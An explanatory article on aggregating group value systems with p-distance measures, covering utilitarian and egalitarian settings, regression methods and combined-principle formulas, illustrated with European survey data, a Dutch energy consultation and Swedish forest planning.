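# Combining several ethical principles when a group's values are aggregated

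## Values, ethical principles and the distance measures that join them

Value aggregation merges several parties' values into a single set on which the whole group can act. The parties may be people, countries or software agents. Papers in the field usually call them "agents", but "members" is a plainer word that covers all of them. Value aggregation is part of social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences become a collective decision. In recent years, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have also taken it up, because a designer who wants a system to respect human values has to decide whose values to use.

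Many of the practical cases are civic. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) discusses participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend part of a city's money. In Paris, about 137,600 people took part in 2023, some 6.5% of the population, and some studies suggest that participants tend to be wealthier than other residents. Aggregating the values of the city's residents could help officials correct for the absence of those who don't take part.

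Members of a group disagree, so combining their values requires a rule, and any such rule reflects a moral view. One rule maximizes the group's total satisfaction, while another protects the member least satisfied with the result. The papers call the combined result a "consensus", although it is calculated and the members may not have agreed to it.

### Personal values and ethical principles

A personal value is something that matters to a person and motivates them to act, such as tradition, security or pleasure. An ethical principle is a view of how the group should settle its differences. Two examples are utilitarianism, which means maximizing total satisfaction, and egalitarianism, which in this literature usually means minimizing harm to the worst-off member.

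In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri illustrate the difference between personal values and ethical principles with two invented citizens. Alice leans towards tradition and Charlie towards hedonism, the value of enjoying oneself. Alice is also an egalitarian, and Charlie a utilitarian. Their city has to place new metro stations, and each would like one close to home. Suppose the city builds only in its most populous districts, away from Charlie's house. Charlie doesn't get a nearby station, but he gets the kind of decision he thinks a city ought to make. Alice objects on principle because the planners have passed over the smaller districts. A planner who had asked the two only about their personal values would have missed their views on how the city should decide.

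Principles can also vary with the setting. A third citizen, Bob, wants egalitarian decisions in the local hospital and utilitarian ones about the metro.

The field uses these terms less consistently. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, note that "ethical principles" is another name for moral values, but then use the phrase for the number that sets the merging rule. Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, treat "norm", "metric" and "ethical principle" as synonyms.

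### What a value system contains

A value system records two things about a member: how actions serve each value, and how much each value matters beside the others.

Judgements of actions range from −1 to 1, where a positive number means that the action promotes the value and a negative number means that it demotes it. Lera-Leri and colleagues require one number for performing the action and another for not performing it. Abia and colleagues add a coherence condition that the two numbers may not have the same sign, so helping at a road accident and driving past cannot both promote the same value.

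Members may judge the same action differently under the same value. The later paper *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of funeral dress. Wearing black promotes respect in Western cultures, whereas Asian cultures favour white.

Members compare values in pairs and grade each preference from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. If a member's preference for environmental protection over economic development is 0.75, the reverse preference is 0.25.

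Trevorrow and Ajmeri supply a full set of numbers for Alice. She prefers tradition to hedonism at 0.8. Asked about a hedonistic policy, she judges it at −0.9 for tradition and +1 for hedonism. To turn these into a decision, they weight each judgement by the matching preference and add the results:

0.8 × (−0.9) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.52

Alice therefore opposes the policy, even though it has the highest possible score on hedonism. This sum does not include her preference of 0.9 for egalitarianism over utilitarianism, which is recorded separately.

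The judgements make the task harder than merging ordinary rankings. Abia and colleagues imagine two people who both put security first, one of whom wants widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. Their preferences merge easily, with security ranked first, but merging their judgements of carrying a gun may produce an interpretation of "security" that neither of them recognises. When interpretations differ this much, Abia and colleagues advise setting a common definition of the value beforehand and merging only the preferences.

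Formats vary between papers. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) keeps the division into judgements and preferences but replaces the pairwise comparisons with weights that add up to 1. In one of its examples, members judge ways of travelling on a scale from 1 to 7.

### The p-distance

To choose among possible consensuses, a method needs a measure of how far each one lies from what the members stated. Most of the work on value systems uses a family of distances that González-Pachón and Romero brought into this debate from earlier research on social choice and on decisions with several criteria. González-Pachón and Romero (2016), in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, showed that three well-known principles of social choice all follow from minimising one distance under different settings. For preferences between values, Lera-Leri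 and colleagues write it as follows:

Uₚ = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ wᵢ · |Pᵢ[j,k] − Pₛ[j,k]|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

- Pᵢ[j,k] is the grade that member i gives to value j when comparing it with value k.
- Pₛ[j,k] is the consensus grade for the same comparison. This is the unknown.
- The bars take the size of the gap between the two, whichever is larger. This gap is the residual.
- wᵢ is the weight, or social influence, of member i. A country's weight might be its share of the total population.
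- The three Σ signs add up the weighted gaps over all members and all pairs of different values.
- p is a number from 1 to infinity that sets how heavily large gaps count.

The calculation finds the consensus grades that minimise Uₚ. A second calculation of the same form finds the consensus judgements of actions. The outer root, 1/p, returns the result to the scale of the original grades. When only one p is used, the root does not change which consensus gives the smallest result.

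The ethical principle depends entirely on p. With p = 1, a gap of 0.6 counts six times as much as a gap of 0.1. With p = 2 it counts 36 times as much, and with p = 3, 216 times. As p grows, the largest gap increasingly outweighs the others, and at p = ∞ only the largest gap counts.

### Six members and four answers

For example, suppose six members of equal weight rate tradition against security, with grades of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The first five prefer security, some strongly and some mildly, and the sixth strongly prefers tradition. Because they compare only one pair of values, the consensus is a single number, and the reverse grades, for security against tradition, would only repeat the same gaps.

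| p | Consensus | Total gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.40 |

With p = 1, the consensus is the median, 0.3. Raising it slightly would bring it closer to two members but further from four, so the total distance would grow. Lowering it would also increase the total. The size of the sixth member's distance from the consensus doesn't affect the result, so the median would still be 0.3 if that member's grade were 0.5 instead of 0.9.

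With p = 2, the consensus is the mean, 2.2 divided by 6, and each grade pulls on it in proportion to its distance. With p = 3, the consensus is the point where the squared gap of the one member above it (about 0.21) equals the sum of the squared gaps of the five below. With p = ∞, it lies midway between the two extreme grades, 0.1 and 0.9, and the four members in between have no influence.

The egalitarian answer of 0.5 represents indifference between tradition and security on this scale, although none of the six is indifferent. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues raise this kind of objection to every method that returns one consensus for everybody. In their own method, each member states how far they are willing to concede, and the group may split into clusters, each with its own agreement.

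The differences in the table can reverse a decision. Suppose the group must decide whether to keep open an old market hall that fails modern fire rules, and all six members judge keeping it open at +0.8 for tradition and −0.5 for security. The formula used for Alice's verdict gives −0.11 with the consensus for p = 1, so the hall closes, but +0.15 with the consensus for p = ∞, so it stays open. The verdict changes somewhere between p = 2 and p = 3.

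The choice of p matters here because the grades are lopsided. If the sixth member's grade were 0.5, the six grades would be symmetric around 0.3, and every value of p would give 0.3. Abia and colleagues likewise expect the methods to give similar results when opinions are close together.

The same drift appears when members judge more than one thing. Lera-Leri and colleagues plotted invented judgements of two objects by 25 individuals. Most of the judgements formed a tight cluster, and a few were far away. The consensus for p = 1 was in the middle of the cluster, and it moved towards the outliers as p rose.

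The effect of unequal weights depends on the formula. If the sixth member represents a group with twice the influence of any other, then w = 2. Lera-Leri and colleagues raise the gap to the power p and then multiply it by the weight, so the weight's effect fades as p grows, and the answer at p = ∞ is still 0.5. Salas-Molina and colleagues raise both the weight and the gap to the power p, so the weight still matters at p = ∞, and the answer moves to 0.63. Results described as "egalitarian" in two papers can therefore differ on whether influential members get more say.

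### Why the two ends carry the names of moral theories

The labels depend on interpreting each gap as a loss of satisfaction. Minimising the total gap then maximises total satisfaction, with a unit of loss counting the same whoever bears it. This is Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which is why economists attach his name to p = 1. Moving the consensus of the six members from 0.3 to 0.5 would reduce the sixth member's gap by 0.2 but increase the others' gaps by a total of 0.8, so a utilitarian would reject the move.

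An egalitarian accepts it, because the largest gap in the group falls from 0.6 to 0.4. These papers link p = ∞ to John Rawls's idea of judging a society by the position of its worst-off members. Salas-Molina and colleagues give the example of a city that can build either a car park or a bike lane. If most residents drive, the car park brings the greatest total welfare, but the bike lane favours the cyclists, who are the worst-off group.

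In the distance measure, the "worst-off" member is the one whose statement lies furthest from the consensus, and it is debatable whether that is enough to represent a theory of justice. Values of p between 1 and ∞ are harder still to interpret. Salas-Molina and colleagues read p = 2 as the search for the most even spread of gaps, and they concede that values of p other than 1, 2 and ∞ have no simple meaning.

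The third principle in González-Pachón and Romero's title, which they associate with Karl Marx, requires the gap to be the same for every member. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave it out because it often has no solution. For the six members, for example, no single number is equally far from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9.

### Who sets the principle

The members' grades for tradition and security don't determine which row of the table the group should adopt. Trevorrow and Ajmeri compare choosing a principle to choosing a voting system before an election. The literature offers three ways to choose a principle.

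In the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues, the designer or another decision-maker fixes one principle by setting p, and the group's aggregated values are then calculated with that p. For the six members, this means picking one row of the table.

Building on González-Pachón and Romero, Salas-Molina and colleagues combine several principles in one calculation, for instance by minimising a weighted sum of the distances for p = 1 and p = ∞. Their approach is intended for groups whose stakeholders hold different principles, and for decision-makers who want to balance total satisfaction against protecting the worst-off.

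Trevorrow and Ajmeri derive one principle from the members' own preferences. Each member states a preference between utilitarianism and egalitarianism on the same 0-to-1 scale used for values. The method merges these preferences, converts the result into a single p, and then merges the value systems. The six members would have to state this preference separately before such a method could start, because a person who grades tradition at 0.9 may be a utilitarian or an egalitarian.

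## Aggregating values under one principle fixed in advance

González-Pachón and Romero could compute a consensus only for p = 1 and p = ∞. In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues found a way to compute it for p between these extremes by rewriting the problem as a regression, a standard technique for finding the numbers that best fit a set of data. Once the designer fixes p, one regression merges the members' judgements of actions, and a second merges their preferences between values. In 2024, Lera-Leri and colleagues extended the method to rankings of values and tried it on a second dataset.

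### The two regressions

To set up either regression, the designer writes all the members' numbers in one long list, b, with the first member's numbers at the top and the last member's at the bottom. The consensus is a much shorter list, x, because it has only one number for each item. A table of weights, A, copies x once per member, so that every number in b stands opposite the consensus number for the same item. The computer then solves

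minimise ‖Ax − b‖ₚ

The double bars stand for the p-distance between the two lists. Each member's entries in both A and b are multiplied by wᵢ^(1/p). Raising the gap to the power p turns this factor into wᵢ, so the formula is the previous section's distance in another notation.

As long as p is finite, changing one consensus number does not affect how well the others fit, so each item has its own solution, like the single grade for the six members who compared tradition with security. At p = ∞ the items are no longer separate, because only the largest gap in the whole list counts.

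The method for computing the consensus depends on p. For p = 1 and p = ∞, the computer uses linear programming, which makes a sum as small as possible within fixed limits. With p = 1, each gap has its own ceiling, and the computer minimises the sum of the ceilings. With p = ∞, all the gaps share one ceiling, and the computer lowers it as far as it can. For p = 2, Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that the consensus is the weighted mean of what the members stated, so it can be calculated directly.

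Every other p requires iteratively reweighted least squares, which solves a series of easy problems instead of one hard one. The computer starts from the mean and measures each member's gap from it. It then computes a weighted mean, in which each member's weight is that gap raised to the power p − 2, so that distant members count for more. It repeats these steps from the new mean.

This simple version can fail. For the six members and p = 3, the right answer is 0.44, but the procedure starts at 0.37 and then alternates between 0.52 and 0.37. For p above 3, such procedures often diverge. Lera-Leri and colleagues adopted a remedy from *Fast, Provably convergent IRLS Algorithm for p-norm Linear Regression* (Adil, Peng and Sachdeva, 2019). It adds a small amount to every weight and searches for the best length for each step, which in the example would lead straight to 0.44.

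Adil and colleagues prove that their version converges quickly for every finite p from 2 upwards. Lera-Leri and colleagues say it is guaranteed to converge for any p, but the proof does not cover values between 1 and 2. This gap matters little in practice, because the simple version is reliable between about 1.5 and 3.

A second point in the same paper affects the results more. The best fit is unique only when p is strictly between 1 and ∞. At p = 1 ("utilitarian") and p = ∞ ("egalitarian"), several different consensuses may fit equally well, and the software determines which one the designer sees.

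### Religiosity against permissiveness in 34 countries

The first test used data from the European Values Study, a large survey programme on what Europeans consider important, with 34 countries as the members. Lera-Leri and colleagues chose two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, adoption by homosexual couples and divorce. They present the test as an illustration of the method and do not claim to describe European values realistically.

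The value systems had to be built from answers to other questions. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its respondents who consider religion important in their lives, which runs from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. Its preference for permissiveness is the remaining share. A religiosity preference of 0.6 therefore means that 60% of respondents consider religion important, but it doesn't measure how strongly they feel.

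The judgements come from splitting each country's respondents into religious and non-religious. The religious respondents' average view of divorce becomes the country's judgement of divorce under religiosity, and the non-religious respondents' average becomes its judgement under permissiveness. According to Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, who reused the data, respondents rated divorce from 1 (never justified) to 10 (always justified). They also gave a rating from 1 to 5 to the statement that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. This rating is used as the measure of views on adoption, although the statement does not mention adoption. The survey also did not ask about refraining from either action, so Lera-Leri and colleagues assumed that the judgement of refraining is the exact opposite of the judgement of performing the action.

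The aggregation was run twice, once with equal weights for all countries and once with weights proportional to population. The table gives the merged preference for religiosity. Religiosity ranks first when this value is above 0.5, and permissiveness ranks first when it is below. The transition point, explained below, is the value of p whose consensus is equally far from the two extremes.

| p | Equal weights | Population weights |
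|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| Transition point | 0.543 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, the choice of principle reverses the ranking. At p = 1, populous countries that lean towards permissiveness, such as Germany, France and Great Britain, lower the consensus to 0.444. Religiosity starts to rank higher somewhere between p = 2 and p = 3. At p = ∞, the weights drop out of the formula, and the consensus in both columns is 0.580, the midpoint between Czechia and Georgia.

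The weights can reverse the ranking too. At p = 2, religiosity leads when countries count equally, and permissiveness leads, narrowly, when people do.

With equal weights, the utilitarian setting produces a tie between religiosity and permissiveness, despite the figure of 0.504. Seventeen of the countries prefer religiosity and seventeen prefer permissiveness. The two in the middle are Lithuania, at 0.48, and Russia, at 0.51. Every number between them gives the same total gap, so another solver using the same data and principle could have returned 0.49, which would put permissiveness first.

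The judgements of the actions also change with p. With population weights and p = 1, the merged judgement of adoption is 0.007 under religiosity and 0.187 under permissiveness, so adoption promotes both values, though it barely promotes religiosity. At p = ∞ it demotes both. Weighting the judgements by the preferences, as in Alice's case, gives adoption a score of +0.11 at p = 1, −0.03 at p = 2 and −0.12 at p = ∞. Adoption's score therefore becomes negative between p = 1 and p = 2, before the ranking of the two values reverses. Divorce has a positive score throughout.

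At p = ∞, the two papers give different figures for three of the four merged judgements. Two differ by 0.01 or less, but the judgement of divorce under permissiveness is 0.234 in the 2022 paper and 0.159 in the 2024 paper. The country figures suggest why. The widest disagreement is over adoption under permissiveness, where Azerbaijan is at −0.85 and Iceland at 0.70. The consensus that minimises the largest distance is halfway between them, 0.775 from each. Every other merged judgement then only has to be within 0.775 of every country's. For divorce under permissiveness, any value from −0.015 to 0.325 meets that condition, so both published figures are correct solutions, and a slightly negative value would be too.

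### The transition point

Setting p to 1 or ∞ has a recognised meaning, but a designer who wants something in between has no obvious way to tell how egalitarian a p of 2 or 3 is. To address this, Lera-Leri and colleagues measure how far the consensus for each p lies from the consensus at p = 1 and from the consensus at p = ∞. The transition point is the p at which the two distances are equal. They call smaller values of p the utilitarian zone and larger values the egalitarian zone.

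For the European preferences, the consensus amounts to one number. With population weights, its extremes are 0.444 and 0.580, and the transition point is the p that produces the midpoint, 0.512. That p lies between 2 and 3, since p = 2 gives 0.495 and p = 3 gives 0.521. The procedure is the same for the judgements, except that the distance must take several numbers into account.

Judgements and preferences can have different transition points, because the effect of raising p depends on how the members' statements are spread. In an example from Lera-Leri and colleagues, with population weights and p = 2.5, the merged judgements are already closer to the egalitarian end, while the merged preferences are still slightly closer to the utilitarian end. A designer who applied p = 2.5 to both would get a value system that leaned egalitarian on what the values mean but slightly utilitarian on which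 value matters more.

This is their main reason for keeping the two regressions separate, which lets the designer give each its own p. A designer who prefers a single p can plot the distances for both regressions and find the two transition points. Both results lean utilitarian below the smaller point and egalitarian above the larger one. Between the two points, one result leans utilitarian and the other egalitarian.

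The transition point is specific to a data set, so the same p may count as utilitarian for one group and egalitarian for another. It is also sensitive to the two end values that define it. If the solver had returned 0.48 instead of 0.504 for the equal-weight consensus at p = 1, the halfway mark would have been 0.53. The consensus for p = 2, at 0.535, would have been past that mark, so the transition point would have been below 2. The transition point is still a convenient middle course, and Trevorrow and Ajmeri later compared their own method with it.

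### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

In the second test, the members were individual people. Participatory Value Evaluation is an online method for asking citizens about their government's policy options. In 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân used it to consult residents about energy. Policymakers and a panel of 45 citizens drew up six options, and each participant divided 100 points among them and explained the choice in writing. On average, participants gave 29 points to having the municipality take the lead, almost 22 to leaving residents to generate their own energy, and fewer than 5 to becoming a major energy supplier for the country.

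The designers of the consultation read participants' written explanations and picked out the five values that came up most: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. Participants did not rank these values directly, so Lera-Leri and colleagues estimated each person's value system with a method by Siebert and colleagues. The method starts from a common table of which values are relevant to which options and corrects the table wherever a person's explanations conflict with it. A value's score is the sum of the points for all the options to which it is relevant.

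Suppose a participant gives 30, 40, 10 and 20 points to the first four options. In the paper's example, cost-effectiveness is relevant to all four, so it scores 100. Nature and landscape scores 90, leadership and cooperation score 80 each, and self-determination scores 70. If the participant's explanations mention cooperation but not leadership, cooperation ranks above leadership.

The result was 795 value systems, all with equal weight. The table shows the merged position of each value on a scale from 1 (top of the ranking) to 5 (bottom). Lera-Leri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.05 as ties.

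| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first place at p = 1. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness leads alone. At p = ∞, all five values tie, and any value that one participant ranks first and another ranks last ends up at the midpoint, 3. In a large group, somebody usually holds each extreme view, so an egalitarian consensus on a scale with fixed ends tends towards the middle.

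The second regression merged the participants' tables of relevant values, in which each entry is 1 if a person considers a value relevant to an option and 0 if not. At p = 2, each merged entry is the share of participants who consider that value relevant to that option. The highest shares are 45.2% for leadership as a reason to let the municipality take charge, 39.6% for self-determination as a reason for residents to generate their own energy, and 34.9% for nature as a reason to concentrate generation in a few places.

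The consensus at p = 1 is a table of zeros, in which no value is relevant to any option, because no entry reaches half. At p = ∞, every entry is 0.5. Neither table would help the municipality choose between the six options, although the participants had clear favourites. Only the intermediate settings preserve the links that people made between values and policies.

Lera-Leri and colleagues also examined how a more egalitarian setting changes the residuals. For the rankings, moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduces the largest residual by a third, from 3 places to 2, and raises the average by up to 8%, which looks like a modest increase. For the tables of relevant values, the largest residual halves, from 1 to 0.5, but the average rises sevenfold, according to the paper. The shares published for p = 2 imply a smaller rise, from about 0.09 to 0.5, which is between five- and sixfold. At p = ∞, every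 participant is equally far from the consensus, including the large majority whom the table of zeros fitted almost perfectly.

The transition point was near 3 for both regressions, somewhat higher than in the European data. Lera-Leri and colleagues also calculate a limit point, beyond which they treat the consensus as practically egalitarian. It was 13 for the rankings and 15 for the tables, compared with 6 and 7 for the European preferences and judgements. In the 2024 paper, the limit is where the minimised distance almost stops changing, but the ranking may still change beyond it. At p = 10, close to the limit, cost-effectiveness has a clear lead that disappears at p = ∞.

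### What the designer still has to decide

The method computes a consensus for a given p but provides no moral basis for choosing p. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave that choice to the decision-maker, who can use the plots of distances and residuals to weigh a larger average gap for most people against a smaller gap for the minority.

Abia and colleagues give more concrete advice, using participatory budgets as an example. A proposal to replace stairs with ramps matters greatly to a few residents but very little to the rest, so it may fail even if everyone who needs it votes. They suggest setting p near ∞ when the organisers want to give such proposals a better chance. They consider p = 1 suitable when opinions are fairly uniform, or when the organisers want outliers to count for little, for instance because a small group is trying to disrupt the process.

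In these examples, the formula takes only distance from the consensus into account, and a resident who needs a ramp may be just as far from it as a saboteur. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which kind of outlier the group contains. Abia and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with intermediate values of p. One such value might offset the low turnout of poorer residents without overcompensating, but real populations differ in many ways at once, and finding that value "is not straightforward".

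The designer makes several other choices that affect the outcome. In the European case, the designer had to decide whether to count countries or people, and both cases required a list of values and a way to turn survey answers into numbers. For p = 1 and p = ∞, the designer also needs to check whether another consensus fits as well as the published one. Solving the regression for a neighbouring p, such as 1.1 or 20, would reveal some of these ties, though neither paper proposes it.

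The formal guarantees of the merged value systems are also uncertain. Lera-Leri and colleagues chose this family of distances partly because earlier research had shown that it has desirable properties for merging preferences. One is anonymity, which means that swapping two members' names doesn't change the result. Abia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2022 method, reply that these findings apply only in special cases. Value systems contain judgements as well as preferences, and nobody had studied which properties a method for merging both should have.

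A single p also treats the whole group as if it shared one view of fairness. Lera-Leri and colleagues recognised this in 2022 and proposed, as future work, a version in which each member chooses a principle, pᵢ. They expected it to require new social choice functions and computational tools, and they repeated the plan in 2024. They also proposed finding communities with similar value systems and calculating a consensus for each. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues have since formed several separate agreements from the same two data sources.

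## Putting several principles into one calculation

A group whose members hold different views of fairness can merge their values without first settling on one principle. It can minimise a weighted sum in which each term measures how badly a possible consensus does by one principle's standard. González-Pachón and Romero combined three principles in this way in 2016, and Salas-Molina and colleagues extended the idea to any number of principles in 2023.

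### Bentham, Rawls and Marx in one sum

Salas-Molina and colleagues restate the 2016 formula. With the signs reversed, so that smaller is better, it is:

minimise λ₁·B + λ₂·R + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)·M

- B is the total gap between the members' statements and the consensus (Bentham, p = 1).
- R is the largest gap (Rawls, p = ∞).
- M measures how unequal the gaps are (Marx).
- λ₁ and λ₂ are weights between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 1.

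Setting λ₁ to 1 leaves only Bentham's principle, and setting λ₂ to 1 leaves only Rawls's. Setting both to 0 leaves only Marx's.

Marx's principle of equal gaps usually has no exact solution. On a number line, only two points can be equally far from a third, so the gaps can't all be equal if three members of equal weight give different grades. González-Pachón and Romero therefore approximate the principle with M, the sum of the differences between the gaps of every pair of members. The smaller M is, the closer the group is to equality.

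For the six members who compared tradition with security, M is 3.6 at the utilitarian consensus of 0.3, 2.2 at the egalitarian consensus of 0.5, and lowest at 0.6, where it is 1.8. Moving the consensus from 0.5 to 0.6 puts it 0.1 further from five members and 0.1 closer to the sixth, which makes the gaps more equal mainly by enlarging the small ones. The total gap rises from 1.6 to 2.0 and the largest gap from 0.4 to 0.5, so both Bentham and Rawls would reject the move.

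The papers also define R in two ways. One formula takes the largest gap on any single comparison. The program that computes the Rawlsian solution adds up each member's gaps over all comparisons and takes the largest total. Suppose one member is 0.5 away from the consensus on one comparison and agrees with it on nine others, while a second member is 0.3 away on all ten. The first member is worst off under the first definition, but the second member is worst off under the other, with a total of 3.0 against 0.5. Salas-Molina and colleagues use the largest single gap in their own method.

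The combined formula can also measure clashes between principles. González-Pachón and Romero interpret the result as how much the group sacrifices some principles to reach a consensus. In the six-member example, a consensus of 0.5 fully satisfies Rawls's principle, because no other grade makes the largest gap smaller. It sacrifices Bentham's principle by 0.6, because its total gap is 1.6 and the minimum is 1.0.

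### Any set of principles

The method of Salas-Molina and colleagues replaces the three fixed terms with a list of p values, P, chosen by whoever runs the calculation:

minimise Σ λₚ · ‖Ax − b‖ₚ, adding over every p in P

As in the regressions of Lera-Leri and colleagues, x is the consensus, b is the list of everything the members stated, and the double bars stand for the p-distance. Each λₚ is the weight of one principle and is zero or more. For example, if three groups each support a different principle, the size of each group can determine the weight of its principle. Each principle applies to everybody, so a supporter of p = ∞ adds to the protection of the worst-off member, whoever that is.

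This version leaves out Marx's principle, because M is not a p-distance. The nearest substitute, though a loose one, is p = 2, which Salas-Molina and colleagues associate with an even spread of gaps. For the six members, p = 2 gives a consensus of 0.37, where the variance of the gaps is 0.030. Using M gives 0.6, where the variance is only 0.009. The results differ because p = 2 minimises the sum of the squared gaps, which rewards small gaps as well as equal ones.

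The designer can also impose conditions on the consensus, such as keeping every grade within the scale or producing a complete ranking of the options. A condition may exclude the consensus that would otherwise fit best, so the fit can get worse but never better.

Every p-distance is convex, and so is any sum of convex terms with non-negative weights. The combined problem is therefore convex, provided that its conditions are too. In a convex problem, an answer that no small step can improve is the best one overall, so standard commercial software can solve the combined problem for any list of values of p.

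### Why the plain sum ignores the egalitarian principle

Salas-Molina and colleagues found that one principle can have no influence on the result even when two principles are given the same λ. In their test case, the smallest possible total gap (p = 1) was 184.17 and the smallest possible largest gap (p = ∞) was 4. When they added the two distances with equal weights, the result was exactly the consensus for p = 1.

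This happens because p = 1 adds up every gap in the data, while p = ∞ uses only one. The table shows the effect on the six members. Its last column shows the results of the corrected method described below.

| Consensus | Total gap | Largest gap | Plain sum | Re-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.60 |

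The plain sum is smallest at 0.3, the utilitarian answer. Moving to 0.4 reduces the largest gap by 0.1 but increases the sum by 0.2.

With an odd number of equally weighted members, the medians always minimise the plain sum of the total gap and the largest gap, although another consensus may occasionally tie with them. Moving a consensus grade away from the median takes it further from more than half of the members, so the total gap grows by at least the distance moved, while the largest gap shrinks by at most that distance. The test case had seven members, so no consensus could have had a lower plain sum than the utilitarian one.

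Unequal weights could correct the fault, but the right weights depend on the size of the group. In the six-member example, the consensus moves away from 0.3 only when the egalitarian weight is more than twice the utilitarian one. If 600 members held the same grades in the same proportions, the egalitarian weight would have to be more than 200 times the utilitarian one.

Adding Marx's principle creates a different imbalance. With equal weights on B, R and M, the consensus for the six members is 0.55, beyond both the utilitarian and the egalitarian answers. M dominates because it adds up the differences between 15 pairs of members, while B adds up six gaps and R uses only one. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size, so M would dominate even more in a larger group.

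### Dividing each term by its best value

To put the terms on a common scale, Salas-Molina and colleagues first solve the problem for each principle alone and record the smallest distance it can reach, ηₚ. They then divide each term by that number:

minimise Σ ‖Ax − b‖ₚ / ηₚ

A term now equals 1 when the consensus is the best possible under that principle, and 1.2 when its distance is 20% above the minimum. This takes some extra computing, because combining three principles means solving four problems.

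For the six members, the total gap can be no smaller than 1.0, and the largest gap no smaller than 0.4. A consensus of 0.3 scores 1.0/1.0 + 0.6/0.4 = 2.50. At 0.4 the score falls to 1.20 + 1.25 = 2.45, and at 0.5 it rises to 1.60 + 1.00 = 2.60. The re-weighted sum therefore gives a consensus of 0.4, which neither principle alone would give. A group of 600 in the same proportions would get the same answer, because the total gap and its minimum would both be 100 times larger.

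Other combinations are less even:

| Principles combined | Plain sum | Re-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 and p = ∞ | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| p = 1 and p = 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| p = 2 and p = ∞ | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| p = 1, 2 and ∞ | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Re-weighting p = 1 and p = 2 gives the purely utilitarian answer, and re-weighting p = 2 and p = ∞ gives the purely egalitarian one. In both cases p = 2 has no effect on the result, although its term is on the same scale as the other. This is because the distance for p = 2 barely changes near its minimum, the mean, while the distances for p = 1 and p = ∞ have sharp corners at their minimums and increase noticeably with even a small move away.

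The correction also replaces λₚ, which was meant to express how important a principle is to the group, with 1/ηₚ. A group that wanted 60% utilitarianism and 40% egalitarianism would have to weight each principle by λₚ/ηₚ, which the published test does not try. In the six-member example, this 60–40 split gives 0.3, the same consensus as utilitarianism alone. The consensus stays at 0.3 until the egalitarian weight reaches about 44%, is 0.4 from there to about 62%, and is fully egalitarian above that.

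### The forest around Lycksele

The test case in *Aggregation of preferences in participatory forest planning with multiple criteria* (Nordström, Romero and colleagues, 2009) is how to plan 13,000 hectares of forest around the town of Lycksele in northern Sweden. The municipality and commercial companies own the forest, and local people use it for reindeer herding, hunting, fishing and recreation. The researchers sorted the stakeholders into timber producers, reindeer herders, environmentalists and recreationists, and let each group judge only the criteria relevant to it.

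Fourteen recreationists took part in interviews, and seven of them completed a form comparing the group's five criteria in pairs. On the form's scale, 1 means that two criteria are equally important, 5 that one is strongly more important, and 9 that it is absolutely more important. Reversing a comparison gives the reciprocal, so 5 becomes 1/5. Salas-Molina and colleagues tested their method on these seven sets of answers. Any set of group answers had to differ from at least one recreationist's answer by 4 or more, which means that on the most disputed comparison one recreationist answered 9 and another 1.

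They ran every combination of p = 1, p = 2 and p = ∞, first with the plain sum and then with the re-weighted sum. The table shows the mean, variance and maximum of the residuals.

| Principles | Plain: mean | Plain: variance | Plain: largest | Re-weighted: mean | Re-weighted: variance | Re-weighted: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 2.47 | 6.00 | 1.05 | 2.47 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 4.57 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 4.57 |
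| ∞ | 3.03 | 1.75 | 4.00 | 3.03 | 1.75 | 4.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.05 | 2.47 | 6.00 | 1.10 | 1.88 | 5.78 |
| 1 and ∞ | 1.05 | 2.47 | 6.00 | 1.13 | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| 2 and ∞ | 1.21 | 1.45 | 4.00 | 1.21 | 1.45 | 4.00 |
| 1, 2 and ∞ | 1.05 | 2.47 | 6.00 | 1.15 | 1.70 | 4.00 |

The plain sum gives the p = 1 result in every combination that includes p = 1. Re-weighting removes this dominance. Combining p = 1 with p = ∞ after re-weighting lowers the largest residual from 6.00 to 4.00 and raises the mean only from 1.05 to 1.13.

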